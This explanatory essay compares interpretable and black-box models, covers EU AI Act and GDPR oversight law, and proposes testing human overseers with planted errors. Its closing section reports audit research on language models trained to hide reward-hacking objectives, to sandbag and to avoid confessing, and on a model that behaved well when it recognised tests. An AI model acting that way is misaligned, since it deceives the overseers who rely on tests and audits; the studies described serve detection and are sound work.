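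All these values of $p$, $g$ and $f$ are invented. Since $g$ is the *added* chance of a repair, it also shrinks as other methods improve. In the heart study, the EBM detected 89 per cent of men's past heart attacks but only 75 per cent of women's when the same threshold was used for everyone. Editing the EBM's curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex nearly closed the gap. Setting separate thresholds for men and women did too, and this worked equally well on a black box, so $g$ was close to zero for that fault.

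Companies can do a similar calculation in money. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) measures the "cost of explanation" as the profit a firm loses when it uses the best rule it can explain, instead of the best black box, to choose customers. It then compares this loss with the expected penalty under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. This comparison covers the firm's costs, but a hospital or court must also count harm to the people it makes decisions about.

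### Transparency as the default

Rudin puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black-box model. Part of her case is the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict a given outcome about equally well. If this set contains many different models, Rudin argues, some of them may well be simple. The ten models in the heart study fit this pattern.

Meeting that burden properly takes work. Rudin warns that researchers tend to report favourable datasets and to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so a published win over one poorly tuned decision tree proves little. The developer also has to try several transparent models, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for yes-or-no outcomes. Models designed to be sparse also took much longer to train, and $c$ does not include that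 extra time.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) more mildly advises starting with simple models and measuring what each increase in complexity adds. It cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the remainder is negligible depends on how serious the resulting errors are.

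INSEAD Knowledge recommends the transparent model whenever the difference in accuracy is "insignificant". If this means statistically insignificant, the rule is too easy to satisfy, because a small enough test will almost never find a significant difference. Fixing a margin in advance, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Trust based on tested performance

Reliabilists think people can trust a model if it performs well in tests, whether or not anyone can interpret it. Grote discusses two versions of this view. Alex John London compares models with drugs. Doctors prescribe many drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. London thinks hospitals should judge models by the same standard, preferably with randomised trials. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma ask instead for a reliable process, which includes validation,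 robustness checks, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

On this view, anyone who wants to use a model has to show that it works, even if the model is readable. Someone who wants to give up accuracy for transparency must also show that patients gain something in return, and the null results count directly against that claim.

Grote accepts that researchers should measure patient outcomes as well as how well a model predicts, but he doubts the comparison with drugs. A drug that works in a trial will usually work in similar patients elsewhere, while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. He cites a model for detecting eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. He also objects that London leaves doctors with little to do except defer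 to the model, and that Durán and Jongsma don't specify how accurate or robust a model has to be.

The objection about new hospitals is a good reason to test a model wherever it will be used, but a weaker reason to prefer a transparent one, because reading a formula would not reveal that a clinic has bad lighting. Grote expects simpler models to be more stable across settings, and the heart study offers a small test of this. When the researchers applied their models unchanged to the next year's survey, the EBM's AUC fell by 0.0016, the largest drop among the ten models. This is only weak evidence against him, because all the drops were tiny and the second survey closely resembled the first.

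The pneumonia model is a harder case for reliabilists. Tests on past records could not reveal that asthma patients survived because of their treatment. A randomised trial of the model might have revealed it, but only after some of those patients had gone home without the care they needed. Reading the model exposed the danger before anyone was at risk. But reading a model, unlike running a trial, can't show whether doctors make better decisions with it.

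Grote's own defence of interpretable models is conditional. He treats the loss of accuracy as an empirical matter and doubts that a regression or decision tree could replace a highly accurate neural network for reading medical images. He puts more hope in neural networks with interpretable parts. His main example is a network that compares each lesion in a mammogram with typical lesions it has learned with the help of radiologists' annotations. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote considers this close, though the gap is much larger than the one between black boxes and GAMs on the eight datasets. He also notes that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would compare, so $c$ is unknown here too.

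If interpretability reduces accuracy, Grote says the choice may come down to values, and he prefers a model that people understand and that works consistently. Writing with Buchholz, he is more optimistic that facts can settle the choice. They argue that in a well-specified setting, either one model offers both accuracy and interpretability, or one of the two clearly matters more. In predicting protein structure, for example, they think accuracy matters more for now, because scientists are still far from understanding how proteins fold. But for a hospital with a positive $c$, the answer can depend on $w$, and deciding how many needless admissions are as bad as one death is a moral judgement.

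Grote and Buchholz also say that several meta-analyses of realistic studies would persuade them that interpretability has no practical value. Their reasons for caution, such as participants' lack of expertise, are fair, but this standard puts nearly all the burden of proof on sceptics. A hospital that already knows its transparent model makes more errors than an opaque one can't reasonably wait for several meta-analyses before counting the lack of a demonstrated benefit against the transparent model.

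### When the data cannot settle the question

The burden of proof matters most when an organisation has too little data to measure $c$. Suppose two models are equally accurate but disagree about 5 per cent of patients. A hospital would need about 12,400 test patients, in addition to those it used for training, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the transparent model's error rate is less than half a percentage point higher than the other's. Caruana and colleagues had 14,199 patients for their pneumonia GAM.

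With 2,000 test patients, chance alone would often produce a difference of half a point. A hospital that treats transparency as the default would use the transparent model, because nobody could show that the black box was better. A hospital that goes only by tested performance would have to either wait for more data or choose the model with the higher score, even though the ranking might reverse with another 2,000 patients.

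For tabular data with noisy outcomes, defaulting to the transparent model seems the better policy. The heart study suggests that the loss of accuracy can be very small on such problems, and someone may find a fault by reading the model. This reasoning does not extend to medical images, where the loss is likely to be larger and whoever proposes the simpler model should bear the burden of proof.

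## Legal requirements for human oversight

In the European Union, the law partly determines how hospitals and lenders oversee AI systems. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of certain AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made entirely by machines. Both laws rest on the assumption that a person with the right information about a model will catch its errors, which is close to the claim that the user studies tested.

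The AI Act's main oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Others are part of products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop a system and sell it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. If a bank uses a credit model developed and sold by another company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

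### What providers must build

Under Article 13, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

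Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to do five things.

| What overseers must be able to do | Closest evidence from the apartment experiments |
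|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | In three of the four experiments, people who saw coefficients did worse at correcting a large error |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | A warning about the specific oddity seemed to help, but nobody tested a general reminder |
| Interpret the output correctly | People simulated a clear two-feature model well, but not a clear eight-feature one |
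| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Participants could always do this, but often stayed too close to a bad price |
| Interrupt or stop the system | None |

The duty concerning automation bias is weaker than it may seem. Overseers have to be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, but people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the legislative history doesn't explain why. It also argues that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility. For instance, a provider can put a warning on the screen but can't control how many cases a hospital gives each doctor.

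The Act adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second person helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 40 per cent of false matches, both will confirm only 16 per cent when their errors are independent, but still 40 per cent when they make exactly the same mistakes.

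### What affected people can ask for

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

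Recital 171, part of the Act's introductory text, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. It also describes the right to an explanation as covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. That word does not appear in the article itself, so it is unclear how much a decision has to depend on the system before someone can demand an explanation.

The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have little practical effect because the GDPR contains an equivalent one. But Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone if a bank employee read a score and then rejected their application.

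### No requirement for a transparent model

None of the three articles requires an inherently interpretable model, so a provider could comply with a black box. Article 13 requires only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, and Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which would naturally include post hoc explanations. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain its decision, which it can do without disclosing a formula.

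A lawyer could still argue that a misleading post hoc explanation prevents overseers from interpreting the output correctly. If LIME leaves out four of a model's ten most important features, an overseer who relies on it may misunderstand the model. But the articles set no minimum standard of faithfulness, and Article 14 doesn't apply yet, so courts have had no chance to set one.

Choosing a transparent model does not guarantee compliance. Deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. In the apartment experiments, the clear two-feature model helped people interpret the output but did not measurably help them use it appropriately. A provider that displays its model's formula has therefore not shown that anyone can oversee the system effectively.

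### The current timetable

The EU postponed most of these duties in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Its stated reasons included delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* compares the old and new dates.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
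| Articles 13 and 14 for stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since August 2026. However, the amended Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market or in service when the Chapter III rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that. This exemption covers the whole Act except its outright bans. Read literally, that includes Article 86, so the right to an explanation may have little effect before December 2027.

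If a lender starts using a credit model in November 2027 and its design never changes significantly, Articles 13 and 14 may never apply to it. New copies of the same model are also exempt. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The same regulation weakened a duty to educate staff. The original Act required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the EU has postponed that duty along with Articles 13 and 14.

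### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, generally bars organisations from leaving a decision about someone entirely to a machine if it has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

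An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited one version of this strategy in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

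The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal had counted as the only decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

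The court based its ruling on what banks did with scores, and their formal freedom to ignore a score did not change the result. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the result depended on this finding of fact, so a score that banks rely on less might not count as a decision. The case also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so courts could treat a review by the scorer's own employees differently. Still, it would be hard to defend a system in which an employee can reject a score but almost never does.

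Frequent agreement alone doesn't show that the employee is failing, though. If a score is right 97 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 97 per cent of cases, but so would someone who rejected a random 3 per cent of scores. To tell these reviewers apart, a court or regulator needs to know whether they disagree when the score is wrong.

### Whether a formula is an explanation

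In 2025, the Court ruled on what companies have to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation.

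According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but "the mere communication of an algorithm" is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

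The Court's objection was narrower than that phrase could suggest, and did not extend to every formula. The legal news site Mondaq reports that it concerned "a complex mathematical formula", an algorithm or a detailed account of the steps. A short point score is much easier to understand. A lender could tell an applicant that she scored 4 and needed 5, and that one fewer missed payment would have given her the extra point. This explanation is probably closer to what the Court wanted than the full table of points without comment.

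A lender with a black-box model could make a similar statement by rerunning it with one fewer missed payment. The ruling therefore doesn't require transparent models or clearly favour them. It does cause problems for the narrow explanations that Zhong and colleagues proposed to protect lenders' secrets, because these can wrongly suggest that a different age would have changed the result.

The Court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see. A national law can't set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. A formula that would not help the customer may still help the authority check whether the company's explanation is true.

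### The assumption that people will catch errors

Giving someone information and the power to override a model protects the public from errors only if that person uses both well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green concludes from earlier research that people can't perform the oversight functions these policies require.

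The apartment experiments support much of this criticism. Participants could ignore the model, but they often stayed close to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment. In most of the experiments, those who could see the model's formula did worse.

Overseers may also face errors that are harder to spot than these. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. A provider that has met them will have removed many of the obvious faults before the overseer sees the system.

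The evidence doesn't show that people are incapable of oversight. In the experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues, people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. A warning about the unusual layout also seemed to help people correct the apartment model. The AI Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers, whereas the apartment studies recruited laypeople who had no responsibility for the outcome. A provider can reasonably argue that trained overseers would do better, but it should have to provide evidence for this.

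Training may not be enough if overseers have too little time. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), a summary by the University of Michigan's Ford School, quotes Green telling the *Financial Times* that the people who review Gmail account bans have many cases and a tight schedule. A nurse or loan officer might understand a point score perfectly and still have only a minute to compare it with the file.

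### Green's proposal

Green thinks ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it gives governments a "false sense of security" when they adopt an algorithm and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm. The SCHUFA case shows how private companies can also leave no one responsible. SCHUFA said the banks made the decisions, while the banks relied on scores they could not explain.

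He proposes to move the main burden from individual overseers to institutions, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification is approved.

A county that wants its judges to use a re-arrest score might today argue that judges remain free to disregard it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made this argument when it rejected Eric Loomis's appeal. Under Green's proposal, the county could count that freedom as a safeguard only if it had evidence that judges recognise when the score is wrong. Without that evidence, it might have to improve the score, use it for something less serious or abandon it.

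This puts the burden on the organisation that wants to use the algorithm, and allows a bad system to be rejected before it harms anyone. But public reviewers can also miss faults, and an agency may treat the evidence requirement as a formality. Approval before use also can't account for facts that arise in one case, such as a credible threat that a defendant has just made. Someone still has to notice that fact and override the score, which Green's proposal allows if the agency has evidence that the person can do so.

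### Independent validation in American banks

American bank regulators relied on institutions long before Green's proposal. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve). They expected banks to check models before use and continue checking them afterwards. The people checking a model were generally supposed to be independent of those who built or used it and to have no stake in whether it passed.

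The regulators called this "effective challenge". It required objective people who knew enough to find a model's limits and had enough influence in the bank to get the model changed. A loan officer working through a queue of applications may have some of the knowledge, but usually lacks the objectivity and influence. Validators also compared predictions with actual outcomes, so finding faults did not depend entirely on someone noticing them by eye.

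SR 11-7 did not require transparent models either. It suggested that banks without full access to a vendor's code could rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing inputs to see how the output responds) and on comparisons with other models. A readable formula would make a validator's work easier, but the regulators accepted other evidence.

The AI Act relies less on independent assessors. Its amended text provides for outside assessors, called notified bodies, for only one kind of stand-alone high-risk system, biometrics. Providers of other stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, generally assess their own compliance. Hiring systems need human overseers in everyday use, but no independent expert has to examine them before sale.

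Nobody has measured how many faults professional validators find during independent validation. They may do better than the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues tested, but a regulator should ask for evidence of that too.

### What the null results mean for these laws

The null results are not a good reason to drop the AI Act's transparency rules, because Article 13 covers much more than a model's internals. Deployers need to know how accurate a system is and when it is likely to fail, even if seeing its coefficients doesn't help them.

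The results also don't count against letting regulators and assessors read a model. The 2026 regulation allows the EU's AI Office to order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. The office can also appoint independent experts. It supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models and systems that are part of very large online platforms. An official investigating one of these systems can spend weeks looking for a fault and can order the company to correct it, whereas participants in the user studies could only change their own answer to one case.

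The results count against treating visible internals as proof of effective oversight. If a provider's only evidence is that the overseer can see the formula, it hasn't shown that the overseer can use the formula to catch the model's mistakes, which is the step that failed in the apartment experiments. Regulators should give a visible formula no more weight than a heatmap or a statement that the overseer has read the manual.

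### Testing overseers on planted errors

A regulator could instead ask providers and deployers to test their overseers. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the security officer notices them. A bank could plant errors in copies of old loan applications, so that no applicant would be harmed if a loan officer missed one.

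The errors should be ones the overseer could discover from the file. In one application, the payslip might show a monthly income of €4,200 while the model received €420. In another, a letter might explain that the applicant's missed payments resulted from a bank's mistake, which the model cannot take into account. The test should use the normal screen and allow the normal amount of time.

The bank would need to measure two rates. The detection rate $d$ is the share of wrong outputs that overseers correct, and the false override rate $f$ is the share of right outputs that they wrongly change. If the model alone is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and each decision is either yes or no, the error rate with oversight is:

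$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

Suppose the model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and overseers correct 40 per cent of its errors. If they wrongly change 2 per cent of its right answers, the error rate falls to 7.8 per cent. If they wrongly change 5 per cent, it rises to 10.5 per cent, so the bank would make fewer errors without the overseers.

Oversight reduces the number of errors only when

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

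To reduce total errors when a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, overseers must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If the model is wrong in 5 per cent, they must be more than 19 times as likely. Overseers therefore have to become more selective as models improve. These figures treat all errors as equally bad, but a hospital might accept many unnecessary overrides to prevent one death.

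A useful test doesn't have to be very large. Twenty loan officers could each review 55 applications, five of them with planted errors, giving 100 errors and 1,000 correct outputs. If officers caught 40 of the errors and wrongly changed 20 of the correct outputs, the 95 per cent intervals would be roughly 30 to 50 per cent for detection and 1 to 3 per cent for false overrides. The intervals would be wider if some officers were much better than others.

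If the provider relies on a visible formula as an oversight measure, the test should also measure whether the formula helps. Half of the officers, chosen at random, could see the formula while the others see only the score. With ten officers in each group, the test could detect only a large difference, so a provider who wanted to prove a modest benefit would have to recruit more. If a small test found no difference, the provider could not cite the formula as proof of effective oversight.

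Regulators have time to develop such tests before the main duties apply. The European Commission still has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 13 and 14, and the technical standards are unfinished. The Act already allows providers to test stand-alone high-risk systems in real-world conditions before sale, and the 2026 regulation extends this to AI in regulated products. Providers could use these trials to test the overseers as well as the model.

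After a poor result, the bank might still need the overseer to stop a system that has broken down, or to hear an applicant who is owed a reason for the decision. But it would have to stop counting that person as a safeguard against ordinary errors, and find another safeguard.

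## Oversight of more capable AI systems

A bank can print the rules of a credit score on one sheet of paper for a loan officer, but it can't do the same for a frontier language model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Such a model produces text by combining billions of learned numbers, called weights, and a single weight usually has no meaning that a person would recognise, such as a price per bathroom. Unlike loan officers, most overseers of these models are specialists who examine them with software tools, some of which are themselves language models.

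The null results from laypeople don't transfer directly to specialists who study language models. But people in the apartment experiments could understand a model and still fail to catch its errors, and specialists may have the same problem. Researchers have to test specialists to find out.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) draws on 25 expert interviews and divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use, and investigating incidents. Auditing most resembles the expert audits of tabular models, and it has the most experimental evidence.

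### Reconstructing what a network computes

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm that a trained neural network uses. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers try to find which activations matter for a particular behaviour and how they affect one another. They call the small part of the network that seems to produce the behaviour a circuit.

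One common method is activation patching. Suppose that a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and gives "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent. When the prompt mentions the Colosseum instead, the probability of "Paris" is 1 per cent. A researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activations of one component, $k$, with those it had for the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 60 per cent, the component's score is:

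$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{Colosseum prompt with } k \text{ replaced}) - F(\text{Colosseum prompt}) = 0.60 - 0.01 = 0.59$$

Here $F$ is the probability of "Paris". The high score suggests that the component carries information about the landmark, but it doesn't show that the model needs the component, since others may carry the same information. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) add in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the ranking of components can change if researchers choose different prompts or measure the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities.

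Another method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature, for example as "legal obligations", by looking at the texts that activate it. The label is a hypothesis, and the feature may stay inactive on some texts that fit the label.

Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Anyone reading a point score can see whether it gives a 24-year-old two points, even if they disagree about whether it should. Researchers can't yet assume they will agree in the same way about what a neural network does to reach its output.

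### Networks trained to be easier to read

Some researchers try to train networks that are easier to interpret, which is closer to Rudin's approach. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights had to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each part of the network interacts with only a few others and a researcher has fewer paths to trace.

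For each of several simple tasks, researchers removed parts of a sparse network until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

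One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit first detects a quotation mark and classifies it as single or double. At the end of the text, it copies the type from the opening mark and predicts the matching mark. A person can follow these steps almost as easily as a rule list.

But this is one small skill of a small model. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while large language models commonly have hundreds of billions of weights. Making a network sparser also reduced its capability, so the loss of accuracy, which is often negligible for tabular data, is a serious obstacle for language models.

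Researchers have tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. If this works at scale, they could study the sparse model to learn about the dense model that people actually use. They would then have to show that the translation is faithful, as with any post hoc explanation.

A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have meanings of their own, far more than in dense models. The models were again small, and included a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model with about 70 million weights.

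Even if every weight had a clear meaning, a person could not read millions of them. The GAM for hospital readmission had too many terms to examine in full, even though each one was a simple graph. Neither study tested whether auditors find more faults in a sparse network than in a dense one, so the evidence so far concerns only understanding.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested auditors directly in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not readily reveal. The objective was to score well with reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, by exploiting errors in their grading. For instance, the model had learned from training documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate,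 so it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

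The result fits the claim that auditors need to look inside a model, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. No result from this design could have been statistically significant, but with four teams in each group, a perfect split between success and failure would have a p-value of about 0.03.

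The design also combined access to the training data with access to the network's internals. A team that finds a suspicious document in the training data doesn't need to understand the network's computation, so the exercise can't show how much interpretability contributed. It used only one model with one objective, which leaves open whether the same methods would find a different objective.

### Audits of many models

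*AuditBench* (2026) addresses some of these problems with 56 language models, each with an implanted hidden behaviour. The auditor is an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and plan its own investigation. Researchers can change its tools while keeping the agent and the models the same, so differences in success are easier to attribute to the tools.

The agent did best with black-box tools. The most effective ones used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that examined internal activations sometimes helped, but less. This doesn't contradict the Anthropic exercise, because the team without access in that exercise had no such agent.

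*AuditBench* also found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which some tools that performed well when tested alone did not make the agent better at finding hidden behaviours. For example, a tool might produce output that points to the behaviour, but the agent might not request that output at the right moment or recognise what it means. As in the apartment experiments, success on an intermediate test did not lead to success on the final task.

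Success also depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and training models not to confess made audits harder. Success rates on implanted behaviours may therefore be weak evidence of how well audits would find behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training.

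*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from AISI, shows how hard it can be to audit a model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team trained some models to sandbag, and another tried ten detection methods but could not reliably tell those models from the others.

Newer internal tools have produced more encouraging results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of a language model. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

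However, the text doesn't have to be true or easy to read. Two people with a private code could pass information accurately in sentences that mislead everyone else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward truth or readability, and they checked their main examples with independent methods.

An audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used the tool and found cases in which the model apparently treated a situation as a test without saying so. On a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines, and some succeeded without access to the training data. Their success removes one of the confounding factors in the 2025 exercise, although the people who built the tool also ran the comparison.

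### Using internals without reading them

An auditor can sometimes benefit from access to a model's internals without understanding its computation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that did this. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

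Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern of activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They did not have to read the model's goals from its weights, because they could change one thing inside the model and measure its behaviour, as an auditor might alter an input to a credit model.

This is good evidence that internal access can reveal a fault that ordinary tests miss. As Nanda and colleagues say, the subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8 per cent may not be the true rate. Subtracting something from a network can also disrupt it, so the test needs a comparison with random changes of the same size, like the random heatmaps in the study of hotel reviews.

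### How much an auditor could gain

Guo and colleagues applied their framework for valuing explanations to a small audit inspired by the Anthropic exercise. They trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. An auditor saw a comment and between one and five of the SAE features that mattered most when one of the models processed that comment. The auditor then had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments.

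Unlike an explanation of an apartment price, these features can give even an ideal reasoner new information, because they depend on which model the auditor has, and the auditor doesn't know which one it is.

The features' value to an ideal reasoner rose with their number up to three, then levelled off close to the maximum. The actual auditor made little use of them. Its accuracy did not measurably improve with one or two features. It improved by 2 percentage points with three and by 4 points with five (95 per cent interval 3 to 5).

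Guo and colleagues can therefore conclude that the information was there and the auditor failed to extract most of it, which a null result alone could not show. Better training or a clearer display might help more than adding another feature, although the fourth and fifth features did help this auditor somewhat.

The auditor was Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized language model used in place of a person, so the result shows only that this model used the features poorly when prompted this way. A human specialist or a stronger model might do better or worse.

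### Models designed for AI readers

If AI agents do much of the auditing, developers may want to make models readable to agents rather than to people. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for tabular data in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*. They asked AI coding agents to invent new kinds of predictive model, score each one for accuracy and readability, and keep improving them.

Readability meant the share of questions that another language model, GPT-4o, could answer from a printed description of the trained model. For example, the description might be a formula such as:

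$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

A question might be what the model predicts when $x_0$ is 2 and the other inputs are zero, to which the answer is 5.97. Other questions were about which feature mattered most, or what input would produce a certain output. Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests and held back 157 to check that the coding agents had not just written descriptions that gave away the answers to the first 43.

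Ordinary linear regression passed 69 per cent of these tests. The neural network TabPFN predicted best among the standard models but passed only 17 per cent. One of the new models passed 71 per cent, and its accuracy ranking was close to TabPFN's (0.19 against 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better). Some of the usual trade-off between accuracy and readability may therefore disappear when the reader is an AI.

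These tests mostly measure simulation and related skills, and the apartment experiments are a good reason to test more than that. Singh and colleagues also gave a package of the new models to four AI agents that analyse data. On a benchmark of 13 datasets with questions that experts had already answered, the agents' scores were 8 to 73 per cent higher than with standard interpretable tools.

This suggests that readability might improve an AI's work where it failed to improve people's. But the comparison doesn't isolate readability, because the new models also differed from the standard ones in how well they predicted. GPT-4o graded the final analyses after the coding agents had spent many rounds producing descriptions that GPT-4o could use. And the agents were answering questions about data, not looking for a fault that someone had hidden in a model.

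### When an AI reader ignores the explanation

Replacing human participants with language models saves money, but it can also make explanations look better or worse than they are. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines experiments in which a language model predicts the output of a text classifier, such as one that guesses someone's profession from a short biography. If an explanation improves the predictions, researchers usually conclude that it conveys how the classifier works.

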